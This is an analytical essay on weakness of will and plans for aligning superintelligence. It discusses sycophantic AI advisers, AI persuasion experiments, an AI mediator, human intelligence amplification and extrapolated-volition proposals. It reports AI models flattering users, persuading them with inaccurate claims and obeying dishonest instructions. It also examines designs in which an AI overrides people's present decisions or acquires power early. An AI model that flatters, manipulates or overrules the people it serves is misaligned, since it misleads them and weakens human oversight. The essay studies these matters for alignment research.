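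These comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The critical adviser may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. If so, the experiments are also evidence that well-designed AI advice can improve conduct, at least for the length of a conversation.

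Flattery changed people's judgement, so someone who refused to apologise after the conversation may have sincerely believed she had nothing to apologise for. Flattery, like rationalising, could therefore make people less akratic without improving their conduct. Costa might describe the patients at length and mention her shares only in passing, and a flattering assistant would give her reasons to vote the way she is tempted to. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, so Costa might hear nothing about people not yet born, who can't give their side.

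Distrusting AI does little to protect people from its influence. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies of more than 2,600 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had written it. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

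Participants also rated flattering replies as better and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Commissioners who chose their own assistants might therefore pick the ones that did them most harm. A planner could instead give each of them an assistant that argued against whatever they were inclined to do. This would at least make it harder for Costa to avoid the case against release.

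### Whether persuasion to act strengthens the will

AI can also persuade people to do things that cost them money. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants exchanged text messages with either an AI model or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

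These results don't show whether the AI strengthened anyone's will. Suppose a woman thinks she ought to give 50 pence but would normally give 20. There are several ways in which a conversation could increase her donation:

- She gives 50 pence and still thinks that 50 is right. The conversation has helped her overcome weakness of will.
- She gives 80 pence because she now thinks that 80 is right. The conversation has changed her judgement.
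- She gives 80 pence but still thinks that 50 is right, because she felt under pressure. She has acted against her own judgement, though the charity benefits.

Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for how much people supported the charity and how willing they were to donate beforehand, but neither measures how much they thought they ought to give. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask participants privately, before and after the conversation, what amount would be right.

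Participants' ratings of the conversations are weak evidence that the AI did more than change their minds. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. The largest gap, 15 points out of 100, was for *implementation intentions*, which are concrete plans for when and how to act. Such plans can help someone do what she already wants to do. But the researchers acknowledge that people who had just given money may have rated everything about the conversation highly.

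About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time. The first conversation apparently did not leave people with a lasting disposition to give, which is what Persson and Savulescu mean by moral enhancement. A temporary effect might still be enough for Costa, who has to resist temptation on only one day. But an AI that can persuade someone to give 21 pence may not be able to persuade her to give up a fortune.

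The company selling the technology could also use the same persuader. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models changed people's minds more than elite debaters did, including several world champions. If Costa heard first from an assistant urging her to vote no and then from the company's, her vote might depend on which was more persuasive, or which she heard last. Persuasion more plausibly supports her own will if she chooses the persuader in advance, knows which side it will take and can end the conversation. This would be like asking a friend to hold her to a promise. A persuader that someone else chose might produce the same vote without making her any better at following her own judgement.

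### Agreement through an AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes an attempt to reduce disagreement with AI. Tessler and colleagues built a system called the "Habermas Machine" and tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. Members of a group wrote their opinions on a social or political issue. The system drafted a statement that they might all accept, and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased.

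People often changed their own views as well as approving the statement. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after using the system but not after only sharing their opinions, so hearing what others thought was not enough to explain the change. They also write in their summary that the system gave dissenting opinions a prominent place, so it did more than side with the majority. This makes simple pressure to conform a less likely explanation, though people may still have felt pressure to accept a statement that everyone else seemed to like.

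It remains unclear whether people moved towards better reasons or only towards the machine's wording. Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval of its statements. People may approve of a statement because it shows each side something it had missed, or because it is vague. For example, Dube and Eklund could both approve of the vague statement that the technology should go ahead "once the risk to future generations is acceptably low".

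In the earlier example, the release would save 1 million people now and might kill 50 million later. Eklund would consider it worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 million / 50 million, or 2%. Dube gives future lives a tenth of the weight, so Dube's threshold is 1 million / 5 million, or 20%. At the actual risk of 10%, Dube would vote for the release and Eklund against it, even though both would sign the same statement.

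A planner could check for this by asking them privately for their thresholds before and after the discussion. If the figures stayed at 2% and 20%, they would have agreed only on wording. If both moved to 6%, their positions would have changed, but they might still have been responding to fluent prose. Giving other groups the same reasons in clumsier language would help show whether the reasons or the prose changed their minds. There is good reason to check even experts, since philosophers' choices in the disease puzzle changed greatly with its wording.

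The persuasion experiments make this worry more serious. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could barely tell when a partner was making more false claims. Among those who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. These results may not apply directly to the Habermas Machine, because the AI was trying to win an argument and a mediator tries to represent everyone, but they do show that people can come to agree with a machine without having better evidence.

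If many groups used the same mediator, they might come to agree with each other because they had all read similar statements. Such agreement would be much weaker evidence of moral truth than agreement between people who had reasoned separately. A shared mediator could also spread the same mistake to every group.

Later discussion has not settled the matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says there is relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, calls the original findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen relationships among the people deliberating. Those relationships matter if people need to trust each other to keep an agreement after the discussion ends.

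### How far the findings apply to stronger systems

Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI companies have already replaced many of these models, so the figures for how often models obey dishonest instructions may be out of date. But newer models are not necessarily safer, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to warnings.

The finding about vague instructions may hold for longer than the finding about flattery, because it depends on people's wish to avoid feeling dishonest. More capable systems can also act on vaguer goals, so people can more easily avoid saying what they want. Flattery depends more on how companies train their models. Companies could reduce it, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they have little incentive to while users prefer it.

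Current models seem to be more persuasive than people because they write more and write it faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. Slowing a system down might therefore protect the commissioners today, but it would protect them less against a stronger system that found better arguments or understood each listener better.

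Enhanced people might be harder to mislead, but knowledge gave only modest protection in the political experiments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Protection may depend on the gap between the person's abilities and the system's. The commissioners could become less able to check an AI's advice, even as their own reasoning gets better, if AI improves faster than they do.

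*Robots in the moral loop* observes that most evidence on moral advice from AI and robots comes from one-off laboratory encounters. Someone who consulted the same assistant every day for ten years might learn to notice considerations she used to miss, or might stop looking for them herself. To find out which, researchers would have to take the assistant away and see how she decides without it.

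## Judging plans that give alignment research to more intelligent people

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The book's website proposes that governments first shut down the companies developing frontier AI. Biotechnologists would then raise the intelligence of some researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, and those researchers would spend years or decades working out how to build a truly aligned superintelligence. They would need to know whether their design would work, but they would not need to be superintelligent themselves.

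It is hard to know whether an alignment method would work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare present researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were close to turning lead into gold. In most sciences, researchers can try again after a failed experiment, but a mistake in the first superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thinking, from few observations. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that even more intelligent people could do this reliably, because they might notice when they were rationalising and stop being overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

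That would cure the failings of Abbas and of anyone who deceives herself. The research on myside bias gives little support for it, though it covered only the ordinary range of intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt and works on intelligence amplification, argues that self-deception is a matter of degree and gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. You would recoil if someone tried to draw your blood with a needle just used on a person with HIV, because you understand infection well enough to fear a virus you can't see. A more intelligent researcher might feel the same about a flawed AI design.

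This is one of the better arguments that intelligence could reduce weakness of will as well as ignorance, because it explains how understanding might change what a person *feels*. However, the needle threatens your own arm, and it is less clear that understanding would produce the same revulsion at harm to strangers. This is less of a problem for the plan than for the commission, since researchers who knowingly released a lethal system would die too. A researcher is more likely to keep quiet about a doubt because she wants credit for the result, or to be tempted, if the design works, to make the machine obey her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that worrying about a power grab is entirely reasonable.

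### Which methods could meet the plan's conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend starting with visibly altruistic people and enhancing them slowly, but whether planners could do this depends on the enhancement method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen compares the main methods against a target of creating many people 7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally.

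| Method | Could planners check a person's character first? | Likely gain and main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Editing genes in an adult's brain cells | Yes | At best 2 or 3 standard deviations, because the brain has already developed |
| Choosing or editing genes before birth | No | More than 3 standard deviations, after a wait of about 20 years |
| Linking brain areas, or two brains, with electrodes | Yes | Unknown, since implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and a major effect within one brain probably needs over a million |
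| Simulating a scanned brain on a computer | Yes, for the person scanned | Potentially very large, but with the greatest risk of distorted values |

Benson-Tilsen believes that genetic change before birth is the method that will work. But nobody can observe whether an embryo is altruistic before selecting it, and a child born with the relevant genes does not start at ordinary intelligence and gradually become smarter. Editing adults would fit the conditions much better, and a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations might be enough for someone already brilliant. But he calls that range an optimistic ceiling, and nobody knows how to deliver the edits safely to enough of the brain.

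The claim that enhanced people would keep human emotions also holds better for some methods than for others. Benson-Tilsen thinks a simulated brain could easily end up with altered or alien values. The deeper structures of the brain, which have most to do with values, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would have to fill the gaps by trial and error until the simulation seemed to work. Planners who care about the researchers' motives should therefore avoid simulation, even if it might produce the greatest intelligence.

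Planners using the genetic method could raise many children and choose the researchers from among them as adults. By then the candidates would be more intelligent than their examiners, and someone like Brandt might easily pass an interview. Records of their childhoods would be better evidence, because even a gifted three-year-old is unlikely to feign kindness for twenty years to be chosen as a researcher. But planners could still learn little from these records about how a candidate would behave with far more power than any child has had.

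Choosing a trustworthy team doesn't address the risk from everyone else who received the enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes open access because he thinks restricting intelligence amplification to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Some enhanced people would then work on alignment, and others might try to build AI despite the ban. He expects research on new AI ideas to be hard to police because it doesn't need a large data centre.

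### Whether values would keep up with intelligence

Benson-Tilsen lists reasons for and against intelligence amplification, and says he does not believe all of those against it. His shortest argument in favour uses the *reversal test*, which Nick Bostrom devised to expose a bias towards the status quo. If humanity would not be safer from AI with less intelligent people, and it would be an odd coincidence for the present level of intelligence to be the safest, then somewhat more intelligence would probably make us safer.

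tsvibt takes it as plain that less intelligence would not help, but his own view of AI makes this doubtful. If researchers are close to building something that would kill everyone, a less able humanity might take longer to build it. The test also supports only a small step. Even if 5 more IQ points would make people safer, 50 might not.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes require more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but it takes a surgeon to know where to cut and what to do next. He therefore expects extra intelligence to help good projects more than harmful ones, which often succeed without it. Persson and Savulescu draw the opposite conclusion from the same asymmetry. Who is right depends on what people already know. If they know enough to destroy the world and lack only the knowledge to protect it, Benson-Tilsen is right. If they lack both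 kinds of knowledge, more intelligence could give them the dangerous kind first.

Among his reasons against amplification, the most relevant to akrasia is that better values may not depend mainly on better ideas. People also need time to put the values they profess into practice, and to examine conflicts between those values and the ones they live by. They simply have to decide some of what they care about. A more intelligent person may be no faster at any of this.

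In a simple model, a researcher reaches a new moral conclusion every five years, such as that she should stop caring who gets the credit, and takes five years to put each one into practice. On average, she has one conclusion that she doesn't yet live up to. If enhancement lets her reach a new conclusion every year but her habits change no faster, she will have five, so she will fall short of her own judgement in more ways even though she is a better moral thinker.

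Alignment research may demand traits that IQ tests hardly measure. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, compared with most work on making AI more capable, it requires more patience, more humility about one's own ideas, and more willingness to drop an interesting line of work that doesn't help. Researchers often know they should drop such a line of work but continue anyway. Amplification programmes don't aim to increase determination or conscientiousness, so even a successful one could leave this weakness unchanged.

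If the correlation between intelligence and patience were causal, the earlier figures suggest that a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in intelligence would raise patience by only about 0.8 standard deviations. In Benson-Tilsen's comparison, the child who suddenly has an adult's strength would get about a quarter of the matching gain in self-control. This is a rough estimate, and patience is only one part of self-control, but it doesn't justify assuming that restraint grows as much as ability.

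An early cohort of enhanced people might also share mistakes. Benson-Tilsen imagines them forming a close community, agreeing with each other too readily and failing to check each other's flaws. Everyone else might trust them too much because of their intelligence. The enhanced people might also be unusually willing to break rules, since cautious people would be less likely to enhance themselves or their children. He gives no data for this. It would matter most in the first cohort, from which the plan would recruit its researchers, and less once the treatment became common.

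### Wei Dai on strategic competence

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raised a different doubt in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He reasoned that if his own IQ was 145, about 11 million people were more intelligent than he was, yet almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years earlier they might not have thought about it, but he did not find that excuse convincing in 2026. He inferred that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, more intelligent people might create new strategic problems faster than anyone could solve them.

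Another participant objected that the 11 million figure assumed a worldwide average IQ of 100, a norm that comes from rich, healthy countries. Revised estimates ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. Wei Dai's argument still holds at the lowest estimate, because almost none of 1 million people is still very few.

A larger gap in his argument is that he considers only what share of intelligent people work on the problem, and doesn't compare it with the share among everyone else. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million most intelligent people work on AI risk, as do another 1,000 of the remaining 8 billion. Almost nobody in either group works on it, but the share is 1 in 10,000 in the first group and 1 in 8 million in the second, which is 800 times lower. Intelligence could therefore be strongly related to strategic competence and still be far from enough to produce it.

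It is also unclear what, if anything, the other millions are doing wrong. Some may have studied the danger and concluded that it is small. Others may think they could not help, or may care more about mathematics. Some may agree that they ought to work on it but never get round to it. Only this last group shows weakness of will, and we can't tell from Wei Dai's observation how large it is.

In reply, Benson-Tilsen suggested that strategic competence is like other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding other people thoroughly. He guessed that each requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. In his view, a higher IQ lets people with those traits achieve much more, while people without them can partly compensate by being clever and working very hard, but only inefficiently. He concluded that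 amplification remains very valuable, and that influencing the other traits, for instance through good parenting, is also valuable.

If he is right, the size of the programme matters a great deal. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the unidentified traits, whatever their intelligence. A team of ten enhanced researchers would have about a 1% chance of including anyone with them, while a population of 10,000 enhanced people would include about ten. The plan would then need to enhance thousands of people to find a few suitable researchers, and it would need a way to recognise them. The other 9,990 or so would be highly capable but lack the traits that make the ten wise.

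### Whether amplified people would be harder to align than AI

The most sweeping objection is in Beren Millidge's *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), which argues that creating greatly enhanced people poses the same problem as creating powerful AI, but in a worse form. We already know that people want status, power and pleasure for themselves, that some of them scheme, and that power tends to corrupt them. We also have far less control over people than over AI. Engineers can copy an AI, read at least some of its reasoning, return it to an earlier state and retrain it, but nobody can do this to a person.

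Millidge thinks genetic selection would not solve the problem, because researchers would have to know how genes affect honesty or kindness in people far more intelligent than any who have lived. They could learn this only from correlations in the existing population, which contains almost nobody like that, or from experiments that take 20 years each. Each person would also turn out differently, so planners would have to succeed with every one, whereas they could copy a single well-behaved AI. If a tenth of the children grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, there would be no decent way to undo the mistake.

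The forum essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, by kh, defends enhancing humans over building AI. It assumes that values change fairly smoothly as a mind changes. Most people already think it very bad to kill or steal, so slightly modified people raised in slightly modified societies should think so too, while a new kind of mind built largely from scratch wouldn't start with those values. The essay adds that human enhancement would be slower, giving governments and families time to respond to each step. Enhanced people would also grow up in existing families and schools, and need the same air and food as everyone else.

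Millidge and kh are partly addressing different questions. Millidge asks how well we could correct a mind that went wrong, while kh asks how likely it is to go wrong. A person could be harder to correct than an AI but still be the safer choice if she starts out much closer to decent values. Millidge disputes that people have this advantage. He thinks the morals we most want to pass on come from culture and language, which a language model can learn as well as a child can, and that people also have selfish drives that work against those morals.

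His point brings the disagreement back to akrasia. A language model that can state our best principles has learned what Costa knows, and that knowledge did not stop her. Millidge gives good evidence that AI can learn moral *judgement*, but this doesn't settle whether an AI would act on it. The same question applies to people, but we at least have a long record of how people behave. It includes many who kept their promises when doing so hurt them, and many who became worse once they had power.

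Kh's smoothness assumption is most plausible for small changes in the brain. But the plan would change the researchers' circumstances much more than their brains, by giving a few people influence over the whole future. Someone with ordinary emotions might behave well as a teacher but badly as an emperor. Millidge's remark about power applies to such a person even if enhancement doesn't change their values. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* worries that it might change them, because nobody knows how to increase intelligence while keeping preferences fixed, in people or in machines.

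One commenter on kh's essay replies that it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, since the others could deal with them. Millidge sees the variety among people as a reason alignment would fail somewhere, while the commenter sees it as protection against everyone failing at once. Which of them is right depends on what one bad person can do alone. Ninety-nine decent people can probably stop one psychopath if taking over requires many accomplices, but they may not find out in time if it takes only one engineer with access to the finished system.

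The same participant would happily leave the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself, each with different genetic edits so that no side effect would affect all of them. Varying the edits would protect against errors they introduce, but not against faults in the original. If he tends to put off unpleasant duties, all ten clones may well do the same.

The programme Millidge criticises is also larger than the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. He imagines spending a trillion dollars each year to create about 10 million people, some perhaps with IQs above 300, on whom everyone else would come to depend. Yudkowsky and Soares want modestly smarter researchers to solve one problem, alignment. Such a group would be easier to supervise, but alignment is important enough that a few bad decisions could do as much damage as the larger programme.

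Some participants in *New cause area*, a forum discussion from March 2026, also fear unaligned superintelligent humans. One suggests that a charity could make free cognitive enhancement conditional on moral enhancement, similar to the second stage of Gordon and Ragonese's proposal. Another warns that whoever develops the technology won't control how society uses it, so good intentions at the start offer little protection.

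### How small lapses add up

Suppose the plan chooses good people, and their work includes 100 decisions where giving in to temptation could ruin the outcome, such as whether to report a failed test or delay a launch that would make them famous. If the chance of a moral lapse at each decision is 1%, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If enhancement halved the rate to 0.5%, the chance of at least one lapse would still be about 39%.

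| Chance of a lapse at each decision | 50 decisions | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Enhancement could change the number of critical decisions as well as the rate of lapses. If enhanced researchers lapsed half as often but their greater abilities led them to make twice as many critical decisions, the risk would again be 63%. Reducing the risk to 5% over 100 decisions would require a lapse rate of about 1 in 2,000, a reduction of nearly 95%. No experiment has come close to showing that greater intelligence reduces lapses by that much.

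The calculation assumes that a lapse at one decision doesn't change the chance of a lapse at another. Real people are more consistent than that. Suppose instead that nine researchers in ten never lapse, and the tenth lapses at 10% of her decisions. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen researcher lapses at least once in 100 decisions is only about 10%. The unreliable researcher would lapse about ten times. In this case planners could greatly reduce lapses by testing candidates on small temptations and rejecting those who fail. Testing wouldn't help if everyone had the same 1% chance each time, because no candidate would be less reliable than the others.

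Shared weaknesses matter more when researchers are supposed to catch each other's lapses. Suppose a colleague reviews every decision and overlooks one lapse in ten. The chance of an uncaught lapse in each decision falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk over 100 decisions falls to about 10%. But if the same things tempt her and she therefore overlooks half the lapses, the risk over 100 decisions is 39%. A close cohort like the one Benson-Tilsen describes would lose much of the benefit of colleagues' review.

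The figure of 63% also depends on what counts as critical. In most research a lapse does limited harm, and somebody corrects it later. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lapse in building a superintelligence would do much more harm and be much harder to correct, which is why they want more intelligent researchers. The worse the consequences of a lapse, the more the plan depends on the researchers' characters as well as their intelligence.

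### The need for decades

Millidge expects the genetic technology to take 15 to 30 years to develop. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve anything, for a total of 40 to 50 years. In *New cause area*, one participant objects that advanced AI may arrive within 15 years, before any enhanced child could do research. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be confident of such a short timeline, and that a pause on AI would still need a long-term solution to follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the plan can't work during a race to build AI, so AI development has to be shut down first.

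The shutdown would have to last. If there were a 2% chance each year that some government or company broke it, it would have about a 45% chance of lasting 40 years. Ordinary politicians would have to keep it in force while the profits from breaking it grew, much as Costa would have to keep her January resolution while the share price climbed.

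## Judging plans that rely on what people would want after reflection

Raising a generation of more intelligent researchers would take decades, and they might be as weak-willed as anyone else. Other plans rely on what people would want after reflecting well for as long as they needed. If an AI can predict the result, these plans don't require anyone to become wiser first.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

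In Yudkowsky's plan of 2004, an AI predicts what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He calls the predicted wish a person's *volition*, to distinguish it from her actual decision, and he uses three terms for problems with predicting it:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, her volition about bananas has spread.
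- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A man who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't, has a muddled volition.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree with it. At medium distance she would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

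Correcting Abbas's estimate of the risk would be a short-distance change. If Dube would agree with Eklund only after ten years of moral philosophy, that would be a medium-distance change.

The AI would act where many people's volitions strongly agree, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. He gives no formula, but if a group's influence were its size times the strength of its preference, the 10% would win whenever they cared more than six times as much.

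He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Where people's volitions diverge, the AI would leave their options open. If those volitions were too chaotic to predict, it would stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the plan, gives the example of an AI that prevents everyone's death, because nearly everyone would want that, but doesn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

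But leaving a question open can favor one side. If the AI takes no side on the release and the technology stays locked up in the meantime, the result is what Eklund wanted.

Before publishing the plan, Yudkowsky changed his mind and decided that his rules about agreement should not restrict the AI from the start, because people might want better rules but be unable to agree on replacing his. He thought the first version of the AI should mainly work out what rules people would want. Arbital also warns that the plan is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, and that a project should first build a simpler system to remove the immediate danger.

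### A simulated thinker and a long reflection

Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a method of finding its goal instead of stating the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

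In outline, the designers start with a mathematical model of a particular person's brain. They define an imaginary situation in which this simulated person has a safe place to think and practically unlimited time and computing power. At the end, she writes down how good each possible future would be, and the AI's goal is to maximise whatever she would write. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a similar definition, in which the value of a possible world *w* is

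U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U. It only has to estimate the result of the simulation, which would take far too long to run, just as a mathematician can have good evidence about a calculation that nobody could finish. Christiano later acknowledged the basic concern that an AI might become able to acquire power before it could reason about such an abstract definition.

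Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), recommend a *long reflection* by real people. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed, perhaps many generations, to work out what is worth doing before making any irreversible choice.

| | Who reflects | Weakness of will | Disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|---|
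| Extrapolated volition | Predicted versions of everyone alive | Mostly absent from the predictions | The AI acts only where the predictions agree |
| Christiano's indirect normativity | One simulated person | Remains unless she overcomes it while deliberating | Her conclusion decides for everyone, though she may choose to respect other views |
| Long reflection | Real people over generations | Remains | Debate may reduce it, and people must settle the rest somehow |

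### Removing a lapse from a prediction

According to Arbital, the predicted versions of people would have better self-control as well as more knowledge. The predicted Costa therefore votes against release. The real Costa hasn't changed, so when the AI announces that it will stop the release, she may believe its prediction about her and still want the money. If she can veto the decision, her weakness of will can again affect the outcome, but if she can't, the AI overrules her to follow the preferences of a hypothetical version of her.

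Yudkowsky recognises this danger between people. He thinks a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions, because it could grant a disastrous wish at once. The AI would give some weight to Fred's present decision, but his future horror at the result could outweigh it. As people became wiser, their decisions would move closer to their volitions, until they could safely vote for themselves.

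This is easiest to accept in Costa's case. She already judges that the release is wrong, so the AI would be enforcing her own judgement, much as a penalty she had arranged in advance would. It is harder in Dube's case. If the AI predicts that ten years of philosophy would change Dube's mind and acts on that prediction now, Dube can reasonably complain that it has skipped the ten years in which Dube might have found a flaw in the argument.

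One possible safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky doubts that the judge's reaction would be reliable. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies us, so a judge's horror would not show that the AI had made a mistake.

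A Last Judge would also have only ordinary self-control. If the outcome required rich people to give up most of their wealth, a rich judge might see that it was right and still answer no. The programmers would face a similar temptation. Yudkowsky would let them switch the AI off but not steer it towards results they liked, and he would give them about three attempts at the whole design. Programmers who disliked the third result would have to keep to these limits with the whole future at stake.

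A long reflection exposes far more people to temptation and for far longer. Someone would have to stop every government and company from making an irreversible choice early, even if that choice would make them rich. If the chance of a serious breach were 0.1% a year, the arrangement would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. An authority strong enough to prevent breaches might itself refuse to give up power when the reflection ended. But a long reflection has the advantage that nobody has to obey a prediction of what they would want. People would change their values only as fast as they could persuade each other, and they could refuse a conclusion they found absurd.

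### Which idealised self to obey

The other two plans assume that a person's idealised self has some authority over her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines a view that would explain this authority. On this view, what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. He finds it attractive partly because it lets people be wrong about what they should value without requiring moral facts independent of people's attitudes. In one of his examples, Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could reflect calmly.

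Siding with the calmer self seems right for Ernesto but wrong for Huckleberry Finn, whose considered principles told him to hand over Jim. A defender of this approach could reply that an idealised Huck would also know more and would have given up those principles. That is plausible, but it means that self-control must not be improved before knowledge is.

Carlsmith asks why wishes about our desires should overrule the desires themselves. A woman who wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't has two conflicting desires. Most of us side with her wish to be better, but the fact that it is a desire about another desire doesn't explain why. Arbital also leaves open which parts of a person should control the others.

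A being that knew everything relevant might also be nothing like the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says these patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He can't explain their appeal to Carlsmith, but says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe's preference is what Yudkowsky calls a long-distance volition. If there is no independent fact about what is valuable, Carlsmith can't check whether galaxy Joe has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about.

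The same doubt arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel contains no false claims or logical errors, but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard its effect as brainwashing, although she knows she would call it insight if she read the book. To predict what she would value after reflection, an AI has to assume either that she reads the book or that she doesn't.

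Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right kind of idealisation, and finds problems with each:

- **Give everyone full information.** This sounds neutral, but it is hard to say what an ant would want if it knew everything, and a fully informed human may be almost as different from the original. Information also leaves open how to resolve conflicts between a person's desires.
- **Use the person's own views about how to reflect.** She may be undecided about this, or her views may be mistaken. Some people would choose a method that protected their present beliefs from evidence.
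- **Use the method her idealised self would choose.** This is circular, because someone has to decide how to idealise her first. The result's own approval proves little, since a person brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing.

He still sees some use in reflection. Few of a person's possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium, and where nearly all of them agree, it may be wise to follow them. But these selves are more like advisers than judges, and the person still has to decide what to value.

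In the discussion of the essay, one participant suggests moving in small steps, with people at each step approving the next. They would first remove obvious obstacles to thinking well, such as the danger of extinction, and only later choose between more ambitious ways to improve themselves. This approach is sensible for the early steps but gives less protection later, since someone can become galaxy Joe in a million small steps and approve of every one.

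### Who takes part and who chooses the method

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volitions of everyone alive when the AI starts, and let those volitions decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. People not yet born would have no volitions in the calculation. The disaster the commissioners fear would fall mainly on these unborn people, so they would have to rely on people like Eklund to care about them.

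He considers having the AI give each person what she would wish for, instead of acting on what people's volitions have in common, but rejects this as a starting point. People who begin with a collective decision can choose to give everyone control over their own lives. If they begin with individual volitions, he argues, they can never change the rules for how those volitions interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time.

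A collective decision can be cruel to a minority. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with a powerful computer create and torture conscious beings, or might exclude the 20% from all later decisions. He calls this a real possibility. He still opposes having the programmers write a bill of rights at the start, because they would get some of the rights wrong and impose their own morality on everyone else. His plan therefore assumes that most people would be decent after reflection, which the AI would not guarantee.

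Whether a plan looks for agreement before or after extrapolating people's values also matters. A comment on the forum post *CEV* argues that people's values become harder to reconcile the further they are extrapolated, so the AI should first find what people agree on and extrapolate only that. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. The contrast suggests that learning can give people new aims as well as better ways of achieving their old ones.

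If the AI looks for agreement before extrapolating, it might preserve Dube and Eklund's shared wish to cure the sick without harming anyone, before further reflection gives them stranger and more divergent aims. But it would miss agreement that appears only after extrapolation. For example, Abbas and Eklund disagree about the release today but would agree once Abbas learned the true risk.

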